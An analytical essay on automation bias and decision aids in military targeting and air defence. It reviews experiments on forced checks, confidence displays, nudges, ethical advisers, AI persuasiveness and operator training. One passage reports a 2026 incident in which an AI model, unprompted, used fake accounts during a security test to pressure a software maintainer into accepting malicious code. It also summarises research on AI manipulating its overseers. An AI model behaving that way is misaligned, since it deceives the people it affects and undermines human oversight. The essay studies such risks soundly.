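Few participants adopted the AI's mistake. In the first experiment, 10 of the 74 people who had judged first did so and 32 answered correctly. The other 32 must have chosen "medium" probability of guilt, the only remaining answer, so the AI had made them unsure without getting them to agree with it. An air-defence operator must either fire or not, and it is hard to guess which an unsure operator would do.

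Agudo and colleagues conclude that the person should decide, the machine should offer a second opinion, and somebody else should settle disagreements. A second operator could settle them when there are few attacks, but most crews could not spare the people during a heavy one.

The effect of forced checks also depends on the person. Buçinca and colleagues found that the checks reduced the share of wrong suggestions followed from 77% to 57% among participants who enjoy effortful thinking. Among the others, the share fell from 50% to 37%, which was not a statistically significant difference. *AI Watchdog* (2026), a paper on manipulative chatbots, cites an experiment with 373 participants in which three forced checks failed to reduce the bias from AI recommendations about psychiatric patients' risk of violence, and worked least well for people who dislike effortful thinking.

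A check may be failing even when the log contains every judgement. One warning sign is an operator who enters "threat" for nearly everything within a fraction of a second. Another is an operator who records sensible judgements but always adopts the machine's answer when the two differ.

### Showing uncertainty

An operator who can see which of the machine's proposals have low confidence can concentrate on those. The officers who will supervise autonomous weapons may well welcome this information. Galliott and Wyatt (2021), who studied how design affects junior officers' views of these weapons, found that ease of use was less of a barrier to trusted deployment than the need for reliable, transparent decision-making and a real ability to monitor the weapon. One feature they considered was a way to see the robot's confidence in its decisions.

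Using such information well is harder. Puscas cites studies in which people performed better when they had information about a system's uncertainty, including when they had to take over from it. But she doubts that telling an operator there is an "87% probability" of a legitimate target would help much. The operator would still have to decide whether 87% is enough to fire and work out what the other 13% means.

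The meaning of a confidence score depends partly on the system's usual record. If 95% of an air-defence system's proposals are right, a proposal with a reliable score of 87% is more than twice as likely as average to be wrong. Most people would probably find that score reassuring. "13 of 100 proposals like this are wrong; the average is 5" would be clearer, if there are enough verified cases to support the figure.

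The experiments give little reason to rely on a confidence figure by itself. Some participants in *To Trust or to Think* saw the AI's confidence whenever it was unsure, and they did not do significantly better than those who saw only an explanation. Turning a confidence score into a flag can also change what people report. In Fogliato and colleagues' study of radiologists, the AI flagged findings when its confidence was at least 0.6. Radiologists who saw the AI's assessment from the start reported 20% of the findings just below that threshold and 48% of those just above it. Among those who gave their own answer before seeing the assessment, the figures were 25% and 40%. The AI's confidence was almost the same on both sides of the threshold, so the flag itself probably caused most of the jump.

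An operator can read a number quickly but, under pressure, may not have time to interpret it. If operators approve proposals marked 60% as readily as those marked 99%, they have stopped using the number. A sudden jump in approvals at a round number suggests that they have replaced their judgement with a rule of thumb.

### Showing evidence against the target

Once a machine has labelled an object hostile, people tend to look for signs that the label is right. A screen can counteract this by showing that the object's height and speed also fit an airliner. A more radical design leaves out the recommendation. *From Evidence to Decision* (2024) describes this as "evaluative AI", a proposal by the computer scientist Tim Miller in which the machine supplies evidence for and against whatever explanation the person is considering.

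In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, Benk and Miller (2026) tested this approach with 290 people in Britain. Participants judged whether a given theme was present among 16 words. Some had no help. Others received recommendations from an AI that was right 70% of the time, with or without additional information. One group could explore the evidence and its uncertainty but received no recommendation.

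The researchers used signal detection theory, which separates the ability to tell two things apart from the readiness to say yes. If *H* is the share of present themes that a person detects and *F* the share of absent themes that they wrongly report, then:

sensitivity: *d′* = Z(*H*) − Z(*F*)

criterion: *c* = −½ [Z(*H*) + Z(*F*)]

Z converts a percentage into a position on the standard normal curve. A higher *d′* means the person discriminates better, and a lower *c* means they need less evidence to say yes.

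Accuracy and sensitivity did not differ significantly between the groups, but recommendations lowered the criterion by 0.19. When the screen also showed explanations and signs of uncertainty, the criterion fell by 0.34, which is another reason to doubt that such additions make people more careful. When the screen showed only evidence, the criterion stayed close to that of people without help. People who knew more about the task discriminated better, but their criterion was no more stable.

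Evidence alone therefore left people's standards unchanged but did not make their decisions more accurate, and it took longer. Participants spent 48.5 seconds on each decision, compared with 28.9 seconds for those who received a plain recommendation. An analyst preparing tomorrow's targets could spare the extra 20 seconds, but an operator facing a missile would need one or two contrary facts that they could check at a glance. *AI Watchdog* cites five studies, with 731 participants in total, in which explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the answer took less effort than solving the task alone.

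The contrary evidence should also come from a different source than the data that misled the machine. If faulty radar data makes an airliner look like a missile, a list of doubts drawn from the same data may be empty. A transponder signal or a flight schedule would be a better check. The measure has stopped working when operators no longer look at the evidence, or when they read it and reject as many real threats as false ones.

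### Varied alerts

People stop noticing a signal that keeps appearing without consequence, and long, quiet shifts make this worse. An alert that changes its form or position may hold attention for longer. Puscas mentions messages that prompt operators to check the system's status, and a British Ministry of Defence suggestion that interfaces should prompt operators to search for particular objects or explore anomalies. These are specialists' proposals rather than results from trials with crews, so the case for varied alerts is weaker than that for forced checks. Mica Endsley, one of the experts Puscas interviewed, thought that operators ultimately stay alert because they have meaningful tasks.

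Varying an alert's appearance does not help if the alert is usually wrong. Suppose an alert appears for 30 of the 50 mistaken proposals and for 10% of the 950 valid ones. The operator then sees 125 alerts, of which 95 are false. After a few hours, the operator could reasonably ignore them, whatever their colour. A better alert would appear only when there is a conflict and would show what it is, such as "transponder matches a scheduled flight".

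Each alert also interrupts the operator's other work, which is a serious problem when several objects are approaching. If operators dismiss alerts more and more quickly, and do so as often when a proposal is mistaken as when it is valid, the designer should remove some alerts rather than invent new variations.

### How much difference does a nudge make?

Researchers disagree widely about how well nudges work in general. *The effectiveness of nudging* (Mertens, Herberz and colleagues, 2022) combined more than 200 studies and found an average effect of 0.43 standard deviations. An effect of that size would put the average nudged person ahead of about 67% of people who weren't nudged. Changes to how options are structured, which include defaults, had the largest effects.

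The same journal soon published a reply by Maier, Bartoš and colleagues (2022), *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias*. Journals are more likely to publish striking results, so an average of published studies will be too high. After correcting for this, Maier and colleagues estimated an average effect of 0.04, which would place the average nudged person ahead of only 52% of people who were not nudged. They left open whether changing the structure of the options works. They also found effects varied greatly, so some nudges may work well even if the average one does not.

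*RCTs to Scale* (DellaVigna and Linos, 2022) avoids part of this problem by including every trial run by two large American nudge units, which test such measures for governments. The 126 trials covered 23 million people. On average, the nudges raised the share of people who did what the government wanted by 1.4 percentage points, compared with 8.7 points in trials published in academic journals. DellaVigna and Linos attribute about 70% of the gap to selective publication, made worse by small samples.

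Neither average predicts what a forced check would do on a weapons console, because most of the trials were about things like letters, bills and benefits. They are still a reason for caution about small published experiments, including those on forced checks. If an air-defence operator already catches 20 of 50 mistakes (40%), an improvement of 8.7 percentage points would mean catching about four more, and an improvement of 1.4 points would mean catching less than one more.

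Smaller effects also take larger trials to detect. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 40% to 60% in the share of mistakes caught, a trial needs about 95 mistakes for each version of the screen, or about 1,900 proposals per version if the machine is wrong 5% of the time. Detecting a rise of 8.7 points would require about 10,000 proposals per version, and a rise of 1.4 points nearly 400,000. An armed force could run the smallest of these trials in a simulator. It will probably never learn whether a very small nudge works, and should be reluctant to add one to a crowded screen without that evidence.

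Success is also harder to define when nudging weapon operators than for most government nudges. A tax office wants more people to pay on time, so any increase is a success, but a weapon's operator who starts refusing much more often could be doing the job worse.

### Ten wrong engagements against nineteen threats

In an invented example, an air-defence crew tries a forced check on 1,000 proposals. The check raises the share of wrong proposals the crew catches from 40% to 60%, but also raises the share of valid proposals it refuses from 2% to 4%.

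| Outcome | Without the check | With the check |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong engagements | 30 | 20 |
| Valid targets refused | 19 | 38 |
| Right decisions out of 1,000 | 951 | 942 |

The check prevents 10 wrong engagements, a third of the total, but 19 more threats get through, so it makes the crew less accurate overall. If errors of the same kind were equally bad, the check would be worth having only if a wrong engagement were at least 1.9 times as bad as a missed threat.

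If refusing a mistaken proposal counts as a correct detection, then by Benk and Miller's formulas *d′* rises from 1.80 to 2.00 and *c* falls from 1.15 to 0.75. The check has made the operators slightly better at recognising mistakes and considerably readier to refuse. If they had only become readier to refuse, catching 60% of the mistakes would have meant refusing about 58 valid targets instead of 38.

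The real experiments suggest a worse trade-off. If the changes that Buçinca and colleagues found applied to these 1,000 proposals, about five threats would get through for every wrong engagement prevented. With the radiologists' results, it would be nine or ten. Neither estimate is reliable enough to plan with, but a designer should not assume that a real check would do as well as the hypothetical one.

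The same check can also help or harm depending on how accurate the machine is. If 1% of the machine's 1,000 proposals are wrong, the check prevents two wrong engagements and lets about 20 more threats through. If 20% are wrong, it prevents 40 wrong engagements and lets 16 more threats through. A software update that makes the machine more accurate could therefore make a useful check harmful, even if the screen stays the same.

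Even exact figures would not settle the question, because errors in the same row can differ greatly in their consequences. The 10 wrong engagements might all have been flocks of birds, or one might have been an airliner carrying 200 people. A threat that the operator refuses to engage might hit a barracks, fall in an empty field or meet a second layer of defence. The system may propose the engagement again a few seconds later, but an interception cannot be undone. The two risks also fall on different people. A missed threat endangers the soldiers at the base and anyone living nearby, while a wrong engagement endangers passengers who may not know the base exists.

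The table also doesn't account for time. If the check slows the crew so much that other proposals expire, the default determines whether threats go unanswered or the weapon fires without the crew examining those proposals.

A commander may be able to improve this trade-off by using the check selectively. Suppose 200 of the 1,000 proposals concern objects in or near civil air routes, and these include 40 of the 50 mistakes. If the check has the same effect there, it will prevent eight wrong engagements and let only about three more threats through. The other 800 proposals will be processed as quickly as before. But they include the remaining ten mistakes, and operators may examine these proposals less carefully, as with a selective banner.

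## Machines that advise or argue with the operator

A forced check makes air-defence operators commit to a judgement but doesn't tell them what they have overlooked, which an advisory machine could do. It might point out that an object is following an airliner's route, ask whether anyone has confirmed that a building is empty, or warn that an attack would break the rules of engagement, the orders that set out when a force may fire. The hope is that such prompts will reach operators while they can still change the decision. Software can also raise the same point on the hundredth proposal, when a tired colleague might let it pass. But a machine that can change operators' minds may also be able to talk them into an attack.

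### The responsibility advisor

The American roboticist Ronald Arkin and his colleagues designed an early example, a "responsibility advisor" for armed robots. *Responsibility and Lethality for Unmanned Systems* (Arkin, Wagner and Duncan, 2009) describes the advisor and a partial prototype. The advisor works with an "ethical governor", software that lets the robot fire only if the mission's orders oblige it to and no prohibition applies. In *An Ethical Governor for Constraining Lethal Action in an Autonomous System* (2009), Arkin, Ulam and Duncan give each rule a logical form for the governor to apply and plain descriptions for the advisor to display.

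Before a mission, operators enter their name, military number and date of last training, then choose from missions that a commander has approved. The advisor shows them each obligation to use force, one at a time, with news reports of relevant cases. They must tick a box for each obligation. The advisor then lists any prohibitions that have changed since their training, and they type their name to accept responsibility.

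During the mission, the operator can override the governor. If *G* is 1 when the governor permits firing and *O* is 1 when the operator overrides it, the robot's permission to fire is:

*P* = *G* XOR *O*

An override always reverses the governor's decision, because XOR ("exclusive or") gives 1 only when exactly one of the two values is 1. The operator can immediately stop a permitted attack without anyone else's approval. To allow a forbidden attack, two people must enter codes, ideally the operator and an immediate superior. The operator must also check off every prohibition that the attack might break, and the system reports the override to higher authorities. Arkin and his colleagues advise against overriding the governor to allow an attack, and suggest that designers might leave this option out so that the system "can only err on the side of not firing".

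The controls favour restraint, but the advice can support either firing or holding fire. An operator who stops an attack also sees a list of the obligations to fire that they are neglecting. The stop takes effect without any explanation, so the list can't delay it, but it could lead the operator to reconsider or to hesitate before stopping the next attack.

The researchers tested the prototype by having an experimenter pose as a new user on two missions. One was based on a 2006 incident in which Taliban fighters gathered in a cemetery. The advisor displayed both the obligation to fire on the fighters and the prohibition on attacking them near cultural property. The other was based on footage of a helicopter attack on men planting a bomb, after which the pilot was told to kill a wounded survivor. For this mission, the advisor displayed the obligations towards prisoners. The tests showed that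 the software could find the right rules, but not that displaying them would change anyone's decision. The researchers were still running experiments on whether advised users followed the rules more often than unadvised ones.

### A critic that writes its own objections

Arkin's advisor can only display rules and explanations that someone has already written. A large language model could read a strike plan, the intelligence behind it and the rules of engagement, then write objections of its own. For example, it might flag that the last sighting of the target is nine hours old, or that a nearby market opens an hour before the strike. Staff could ask it to explain an objection or check another source. This would suit a planning team with an afternoon to work better than an air-defence operator with a few seconds to decide.

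A language model's objections are harder to predict than those of rule-based software. Arkin and his colleagues avoided machine learning in nearly all of their ethical software and allowed no learned changes during a mission, so that people could inspect every rule beforehand. Nobody can inspect a language model's objections before it writes them. It might invent a school near the target or miss a real one, and staff who rely on it to find problems may take a lack of objections as evidence that the plan is sound.

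Changing one instruction, from finding reasons against a strike to finding reasons against delay, can turn a model from a critic into an advocate for attack. Staff who see only the model's output may not know which instruction it received.

### Two opposite pieces of advice

In *Robots in the moral loop*, Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues (2025) tested whether an assistant's advice would change a cadet's moral judgement. They followed 62 US military cadets, with an average age of 19, through a three-month course in military strategy. They randomly assigned 21 to a human assistant and 41 to a robot with a humanlike face. Both assistants gathered intelligence, checked targets and analysed threats in a realistic command-post simulation.

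Afterwards, each cadet considered an imaginary war and chose one of five ways to divide the deaths between soldiers and civilians. The options ranged from all the soldiers and no civilians dying (about 6 million deaths) to all the civilians and no soldiers dying (about 4 million deaths), with three compromises in between.

The cadets first answered without advice. Their assistant then recommended in writing that they minimise total deaths, which favoured sacrificing the civilians. They answered again, the same assistant recommended minimising civilian deaths, and they gave a final answer.

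| | Human assistant | Robot assistant | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cadets | 21 | 41 | 62 |
| Changed their answer after the first advice | 10 | 20 | 30 |
| Of those, changed again after the opposite advice | 10 | 18 | 28 |

On a scale from 1 (save all the civilians) to 5 (save all the soldiers), the median answer rose from 2 to 3 after the first advice and returned to 2 after the second. The two assistants had similar effects, but the groups were small. By a rough calculation, the difference between the groups in the share of cadets who changed their answer after the first advice has a margin of error of plus or minus 26 percentage points. The experiment therefore found no evidence that cadets discount a robot's moral advice, but it doesn't rule out that they discount it considerably.

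Of the 30 cadets who changed their answer after the first advice, 16 ended where they had begun and 14 did not. Tossell and colleagues interpret the 14 as cadets who integrated the new advice into a lasting change, but their other totals suggest otherwise. After the second advice, 34 cadets changed their answer, all in favour of civilians, and six of them had not changed after the first. In the end, 19 cadets were more protective of civilians than at the start and one was less so. The 19 include those six, so the other 13 must come from the group of 14. These 13 had moved past their starting point towards the advice they heard last, so the first advice had no visible effect on their final answers.

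Few cadets said that they were simply following the assistant. In the robot group, the share who justified their answer by the number of lives saved fell from 49% after the first advice to 22% after the second, while the share who mentioned protecting civilians rose from 34% to 59%. The assistant's reasons may have persuaded the cadets, or the cadets may have found reasons afterwards to justify the answer it had suggested. Some openly distrusted the robot, and one wrote, "He is a computer program and does not know moral correctness." Some cadets also had little regard for the human assistants. One called his an idiot, and another could not remember who the assistant was.

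### What the cadets' answers leave open

Every cadet received advice, so the experiment can't show how many would have changed their answer without it. Some people change their answer when they have more time to think, or because being asked again makes them suspect they were wrong. Such changes should go in both directions, but nearly all the cadets who changed their answer followed the advice. The advice therefore probably had some effect, though the figure of 30 out of 62 may overstate it.

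The fixed order of the advice is a bigger problem for the conclusions. Tossell and colleagues describe the second change as a "moral rebound", in which people reassert their own values. But the advice that matched most cadets' values was also the advice they heard last, so they may just have been following it. The researchers could have separated these explanations by giving half the cadets the two recommendations in the opposite order. If cadets returned to protecting civilians whichever recommendation came last, that would support the idea of a rebound, whereas moving towards the latest recommendation in either order would suggest they were following advice.

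The dilemma also bore little resemblance to operating a weapon. The cadets had no countdown or doubtful radar track, and no operator chooses how to distribute 4 million deaths. Tossell and colleagues measured how cadets weighed soldiers' lives against civilians' lives when they had all the facts. An air-defence operator is usually unsure of the facts, knowing that nobody should shoot down an airliner but not whether this object is one.

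### An aggressive machine and a conservative one

Salatino and colleagues (2025), in *Influence of AI behavior on human moral decisions, agency, and responsibility*, used a task much closer to the operator's job. Cadets played drone operators on a battlefield and decided whether to attack, based on whether enemies were present and the risk of harming others. They made one block of decisions without AI support, one with an "aggressive" AI and one with a "conservative" AI. Each block mixed morally difficult cases with two kinds of case that posed no moral problem. In the difficult cases, the AI's input influenced the cadets' decisions.

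Because it included a block without AI, this experiment is better evidence than the war dilemma that a machine's advice can change decisions about attacks. It does not show that the two AIs were equally influential, or that either improved the decisions. A morally difficult case may have no agreed right answer, so a change towards the machine's view cannot be judged an improvement or an error until someone specifies what the operator should have done.

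Salatino and colleagues also measured the cadets' sense of agency, the feeling of causing an outcome. An indirect measure of it rose in the morally difficult situations, but when asked directly, cadets reported less responsibility when they worked with either AI. Dolan (2026), in *The bystander effect applies to virtual agents, new psychology research shows*, describes a similar mismatch outside the military. People working beside a virtual partner felt less responsible, even though their brain activity showed them tracking their own actions more closely.

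Operators felt less responsible with the conservative AI, which complicates the case for ethical advisers. A machine that advises restraint might prevent some wrong attacks but also make operators feel that the decision is less their own. If an armed force keeps operators partly so that someone can answer for each attack, it needs to measure their sense of responsibility as well as the number of errors.

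### How persuasive AI has become

The robots in these experiments gave brief or fixed advice, but today's language models can argue at length. The best evidence on how well they argue is a preprint, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026). Its four experiments, with 6,923 people, compared AI with human persuaders in text conversations. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who researched the topics in advance and could win up to £1,000.

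In conversations about British policy, AI moved people's agreement by about 13 points on a 100-point scale, and the debaters moved it by about 8. In another experiment, people could donate part of a £1 bonus to charity. AI raised the average donation by 21.3 pence, compared with 6.6 pence for professional canvassers.

AI's advantage seems to come from how much it can write. Its replies averaged 294 words and began in under a second, while debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers limited the AI to roughly human length and speed, it did no better than debaters with extra coaching. The number of factual claims in a conversation predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate ones. People were also poor at spotting false claims. Their sense that their partner had lied was almost unrelated to the share of statements that were inaccurate.

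The volume of argument an AI can supply matters more for planners than for console operators. At an ordinary reading speed, 294 words take more than a minute, so an air-defence operator would still be reading when the missile arrived. The operator might well defer to a short message, as people did to the robot in Holbrook and colleagues' experiments, but that would not depend on the AI's ability to supply dozens of arguments. A planner who discusses tomorrow's strike with a chatbot for a quarter of an hour is in nearly the same position as the participants in the policy conversations, which lasted a median of 14 minutes.

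A planner would also know more about the subject, but Hackenburg and colleagues' participants with more prior knowledge were only slightly better protected. AI's advantage over human persuaders was 5.4 points for them and 7.0 for people who knew less. However, the participants were paid volunteers chatting with strangers about policies they had no power over, and nobody in these experiments had to decide whether to kill. A targeting officer also has colleagues, legal advice and a professional interest in not being wrong.

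When the researchers contacted participants again five to ten months later, AI's effect on attitudes had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. This decline is less reassuring for an adviser that argues for a strike than it would be for an election campaign a year away, because the effect has to last only until someone approves the strike.

Telling people what the machine is designed to do may help. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) reports that disclosing a chatbot's persuasive intent reduced its influence, in an experiment where 95.7% of its claims passed an accuracy threshold. On a targeting system, the label might read "This adviser looks only for reasons not to strike". The label would be honest, but it could make staff discount a correct warning about a hospital as well as a mistaken one. A commander would have to test whether it helped staff tell good warnings from bad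 ones or only made them harder to persuade.

It is less clear whether an adviser would become much more persuasive by learning each operator's habits. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) describes conflicting results on personalised persuasion. Matz and colleagues found that messages tailored to a person's psychological profile were significantly more persuasive, while an earlier study by Hackenburg and colleagues found only small effects.

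All these experiments used AI that people had instructed to persuade. *AI Persuasion as a Threat to Human Control* (Levy, Yang and Pelrine, 2026) considers AI that might mislead or manipulate the people meant to oversee it. It opens with an incident from July 2026, when an Anthropic model used fake accounts during a security test to press the maintainer of a public software project to accept malicious code. Nobody had prompted the model to do this, and the attempt failed because people were vigilant.

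Levy and colleagues list military decision support and autonomous weapons among the five settings that concern them most, but all five scenarios they develop take place at AI companies. They surveyed eight experts, who estimated on average that a misaligned AI (one pursuing goals its developers did not intend) would raise the chance of a harmful decision by 20 to 30 percentage points. These estimates are guesses that varied widely between experts, and they have not yet been tested in experiments with people. The paper also excludes automation bias, because by its definition an operator who accepts a wrong label without any argument has not been persuaded. It therefore offers little evidence of how often weapon operators would give in, but it gives armed forces a reason to test what an AI adviser tells people when its designers have not instructed it to take a side.

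Levy and colleagues mention one defence, having other software rewrite the machine's messages in neutral language. On a targeting system, this could turn "Delay now will cost our soldiers their lives" into "Delay raises the estimated risk to friendly forces". This removes some emotional pressure but won't correct a bad estimate or restore a fact the machine left out.

### Can advice push as easily towards attack?

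The evidence supports at least part of the objection to ethical advisers. In the cadet study, the same assistants gave both recommendations. The first favoured accepting more civilian deaths, and nearly half the cadets changed their answer after receiving it. The drone operators in Salatino and colleagues' study were influenced by machines designed with opposite tendencies. An armed force that trains operators to listen to a cautious adviser can't assume they will stop listening if an update makes it aggressive.

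It is harder to establish that a machine could persuade operators to attack as easily as to hold fire. Just over half the cadets kept their answer after the first advice, and one who partly changed their answer said that choosing to kill only civilians "would make me a monster". Holbrook and colleagues' results also suggest that advice to attack may meet more resistance than advice to hold fire. That resistance may be weaker in air defence, where the target looks like a missile and hesitation puts colleagues at risk, but neither experiment tested such a case.

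The content of the advice also matters. A designer can turn "Refuse this engagement" into advice to attack by replacing one word, and can just as quickly change "Remember your duty to the passengers" to "Remember your duty to your comrades". A factual message such as "The transponder matches a flight that took off twelve minutes ago" is different, because the operator can check it and an honest adviser can display it only when there is such a flight. Its effect therefore depends on what is in the sky as well as on what the designer wants.

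A machine adviser can be one-sided even when every fact it reports is accurate. It could report every nearby airliner but never mention what an incoming missile might hit if the operator doesn't intercept it, or it could do the reverse. Limiting advisers to facts that operators can check makes it harder to hide attempts to steer them, but the designer still chooses which facts operators see.

Arkin's controls offer another kind of protection by making it harder to carry out a forbidden attack than to stop an attack. If a misleading adviser has a 20% chance of persuading any one person to lift a prohibition, it has a 4% chance of persuading two people who judge independently. But if both read the same persuasive message on the same screen, their judgements aren't independent and the chance could be close to 20%. The second person should therefore examine the evidence before seeing the advice.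 This takes time, so in an air-defence battle, a real threat that the governor wrongly forbids the crew to engage will probably get through before two people can agree. Requiring two people to agree also does nothing about attacks that the governor already permits.

### Showing both sides together

Tossell and colleagues recommend that advisers show competing values at the same time, so that people can see the trade-off and reflect on it, but they did not test this. Showing both sides together would at least prevent either from being presented last, which may have mattered a great deal to their cadets. One side would still have to appear at the top of the screen, so a trial should vary which one does.

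A balanced layout can also misrepresent the evidence. Suppose that each proposal in the air-defence example comes with one reason to fire and one reason to refuse. Two invented reasons to refuse might look equally serious:

| Reason to refuse | Mistaken proposals with this feature | Real threats with this feature | Chance that the proposal is mistaken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flight path matches a scheduled airliner | 40 of 50 | 38 of 950 | 51% |
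| No second sensor has confirmed the object | 45 of 50 | 570 of 950 | 7% |

Each reason not to fire takes up one line on the screen, opposite one reason to fire. The first makes the proposal about as likely to be wrong as right, while the second barely raises the chance of error above the usual 5%. An operator who treated them alike would either ignore a warning about an airliner or refuse to fire on hundreds of real threats. The screen therefore needs to be designed so that the operator can see at a glance how strong each reason is.

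If language models wrote the arguments, both sides would also need the same length limit. The number of claims predicted persuasion in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, so the model that wrote more might otherwise win the debate. Even short arguments take time to weigh, as Benk and Miller found with their evidence-only display.

Some disagreements will remain even if the screen shows every fact correctly. Knowing how likely an object is to be an airliner does not settle how much risk to soldiers is acceptable to avoid hitting one. Commanders should decide as much of that as they can in advance, within the law, because otherwise the adviser's designer may decide it through the choice of words or the order in which options are listed.

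A useful trial would compare operators who get no advice with those who get only reasons to attack, only reasons for restraint, or both. If the two kinds of one-sided advice shift decisions in opposite directions and two-sided advice does not, then showing both sides steers operators less. To be worth showing, two-sided advice must also help operators rely on the system when it is right and overrule it when it is wrong.

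## Training and accountability as alternatives to nudging

A changed default or an on-screen warning influences air-defence operators while they are deciding. An armed force can also teach operators beforehand which mistakes the machine makes, or tell them that they will have to justify their choices afterwards. Both approaches leave the screen unchanged, so they depend on the operator's own knowledge and motivation.

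### What works with seconds to decide

Suppose the system labels a climbing airliner as a hostile missile. A nudge could make refusal the default, so that the system doesn't fire if the operator does nothing. Training that acts as a "boost" teaches the operator to recognise how an airliner climbs, a skill that is useful on any console. Accountability gives the operator more reason to check the aircraft's altitude before approving an attack, because they know an officer will replay the engagement the next day and ask them to explain their decision.

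When an operator has four seconds left, only the default requires nothing from them. Operators can recognise a pattern fast enough if they have practised until it is obvious at a glance, but a lesson that calls for step-by-step reasoning will be useless. Accountability has to take effect earlier, by influencing how carefully operators prepare and scan the screen, and they can explain their decision after the attack. Requiring a written reason during the countdown would cause the same delays as other forced checks. A planner choosing tomorrow's targets has time to apply a lesson and write down reasons before deciding.

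### Teaching people about the error

*Automation*, a report to NASA by the psychologist Linda Skitka, describes a simulated flying experiment that directly compared training with an on-screen prompt. Working alone or in pairs, 144 students used a joystick to keep a moving target centred while watching gauges and a map. An automated aid announced events and told them which button to press. The students knew that the aid could be wrong and that the gauges and map were always right. The aid gave a wrong instruction six times and failed to announce an event six times.

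Skitka told one group of students that they could check the aid's instructions and a second group that they had to. She told a third group that they had to check and taught them about the two errors people make with such aids: following a wrong instruction and missing an event the aid has not announced. Half the students in each group also saw the word "Verify" beside every instruction.

| Training | Wrong instructions followed, out of 6 |
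|---|---|
| Told they could check | 3.84 |
| Told they must check | 3.31 |
| Told they must check and taught about the errors | 2.59 |

Adding a second crew member made no difference, and neither did the prompt, perhaps because it accompanied every instruction and so didn't show which ones were wrong. Skitka reports that the students who learned about the errors did significantly better than both other groups. However, a rough calculation from the published averages and spreads suggests that chance could explain their advantage over the second group, though probably not over the first.

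Even the best group followed 43% of the wrong instructions, and no form of training reduced the number of unannounced events that students missed. An air-defence crew with similar training might question more of the system's proposals but still overlook a missile that the system had failed to detect. The students also flew straight after the lesson, so the experiment didn't test whether the benefit would last, as the effect of a boost should.

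Skitka also did not report whether the training made students suspicious enough to ignore correct instructions. Ignoring them could have worsened performance, because the aid was useful overall. In an earlier experiment in the same report, students with the aid responded correctly to about 89 of 100 events, compared with 84 for students without it, although those with the aid missed far more of the six events that it did not announce.

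### A little knowledge of AI

Another approach is to teach operators about AI in general. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, examined how people's knowledge of AI relates to their willingness to take its advice. They surveyed 1,000 adults in each of nine countries: Australia, Britain, China, France, Japan, Russia, South Korea, Sweden and the United States. In China and Russia, they included only city dwellers.

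Participants had to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own country or an adversary. After five practice rounds with feedback, they had seven or ten seconds to judge each of ten pictures in which part of the aircraft was hidden. In most rounds, an AI or a human analyst then offered an identification, which was right or wrong at random, and participants could change their answer. The researchers described some advisers as extensively tested and others as still in testing.

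Horowitz and Kahn measured familiarity with AI (whether people had heard or read about it), knowledge (two quiz questions) and experience (programming and use of AI applications). Their statistical model gives these chances that a participant would switch answers after advice from an AI:

| Measure | At the lowest score | At the peak | At the highest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiarity | 19% | 29% | 22% |
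| Knowledge | 22% | 25% | 16% |
| Experience | 20% | 25% | 18% |
| All three combined | 20% | 25% | 16% |

Horowitz and Kahn compare the pattern to the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate their understanding. If a course had the same effect, an hour's introduction to AI could leave a complete novice more deferential than before. But the survey compared different people and did not train anyone, so those with middling scores may have differed from the rest in other ways. The upper end of the curve is also uncertain, because three-quarters of participants scored below about 0.31 on a combined scale from 0 to 1, and only 25 people answered both quiz questions correctly.

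It is also unclear which participants relied on the AI too much. On average, they identified 2.65 of the five practice aircraft correctly, barely above the 2.5 expected from guessing. Someone who is guessing loses nothing by switching to the AI's answer, even if that answer is also a guess. Switching rates alone therefore don't show whether participants had automation bias or were responding sensibly to not knowing the answer.

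More encouragingly, among people who had done badly in practice, the share of switches that corrected a mistake rather than introduced one rose from about 50% for those with the least background in AI to nearly 70% for those with the most. People who got every practice aircraft right also switched less often after AI advice (18% of the time) than those who got none right (over 25%). For an air-defence crew, learning to recognise aircraft may be at least as useful as learning how AI works.

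Kahn and colleagues used the same task to compare 236 West Point cadets with 702 civilians aged 25 or under who had attended university. In the easier rounds, the cadets switched to an AI's wrong answer in 3.9% of trials and the civilians in 9.0%. For only the trials with wrong advice, the researchers' model estimates rates of 8.3% and 18.2%. The cadets also switched more often when the adviser was well tested than when it was still in testing (8.5% against 4.6%), while the civilians switched at nearly the same rate in both cases.

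The academy teaches all its cadets about working with AI, and this training or the academy's selection process may explain the result. The cadets also identified 77% of the practice aircraft correctly, compared with 52% for the civilians. Their advantage remained after the researchers adjusted for practice scores and background in AI, and neither predicted who would follow wrong advice. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot prove training caused the difference.

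They also report that cadets and civilians rejected correct advice about equally often, in 44.4% and 45.1% of trials. This would suggest that the cadets' caution had no downside, but the measure is doubtful. The totals closely match the number of easier rounds with AI advice, including those in which the AI agreed with the participant. If the researchers counted all these rounds, a cadet who gave the right answer and kept it when the AI agreed would count as having rejected correct advice.

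### Patriot and Aegis

*AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) draws on actual operations to compare two American air-defence systems, the Army's Patriot and the Navy's Aegis. Both systems track aircraft and missiles and guide interceptors towards them. They can leave identification and firing to the crew, identify threats for the crew to engage, or fire automatically unless someone intervenes.

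The Army preferred automatic operation because it was faster, and its 2002 guidance made automatic engagement the default. Critics said that Army training emphasised "rote drills versus the exercise of high-level judgment". Patriot's success in the 1991 Gulf War had also encouraged trust in the system. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot was involved in three friendly-fire incidents, including the shootdowns of the British Tornado and the American F/A-18, which killed three people. In some of these incidents, Patriot was not in automatic mode, and an operator confirmed the engagement of a misidentified aircraft.

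The Navy gave its crews a larger role. Several qualified sailors take part in identifying each radar track, and a 1991 training manual warned that the equipment for recognising friendly aircraft might be faulty. Yet it was the crew of an Aegis ship, the Vincennes, that shot down the Iranian airliner, killing nearly 300 people. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita conclude that an organisation's training and doctrine can make automation bias more or less likely, but that neither service's approach removes the risk.

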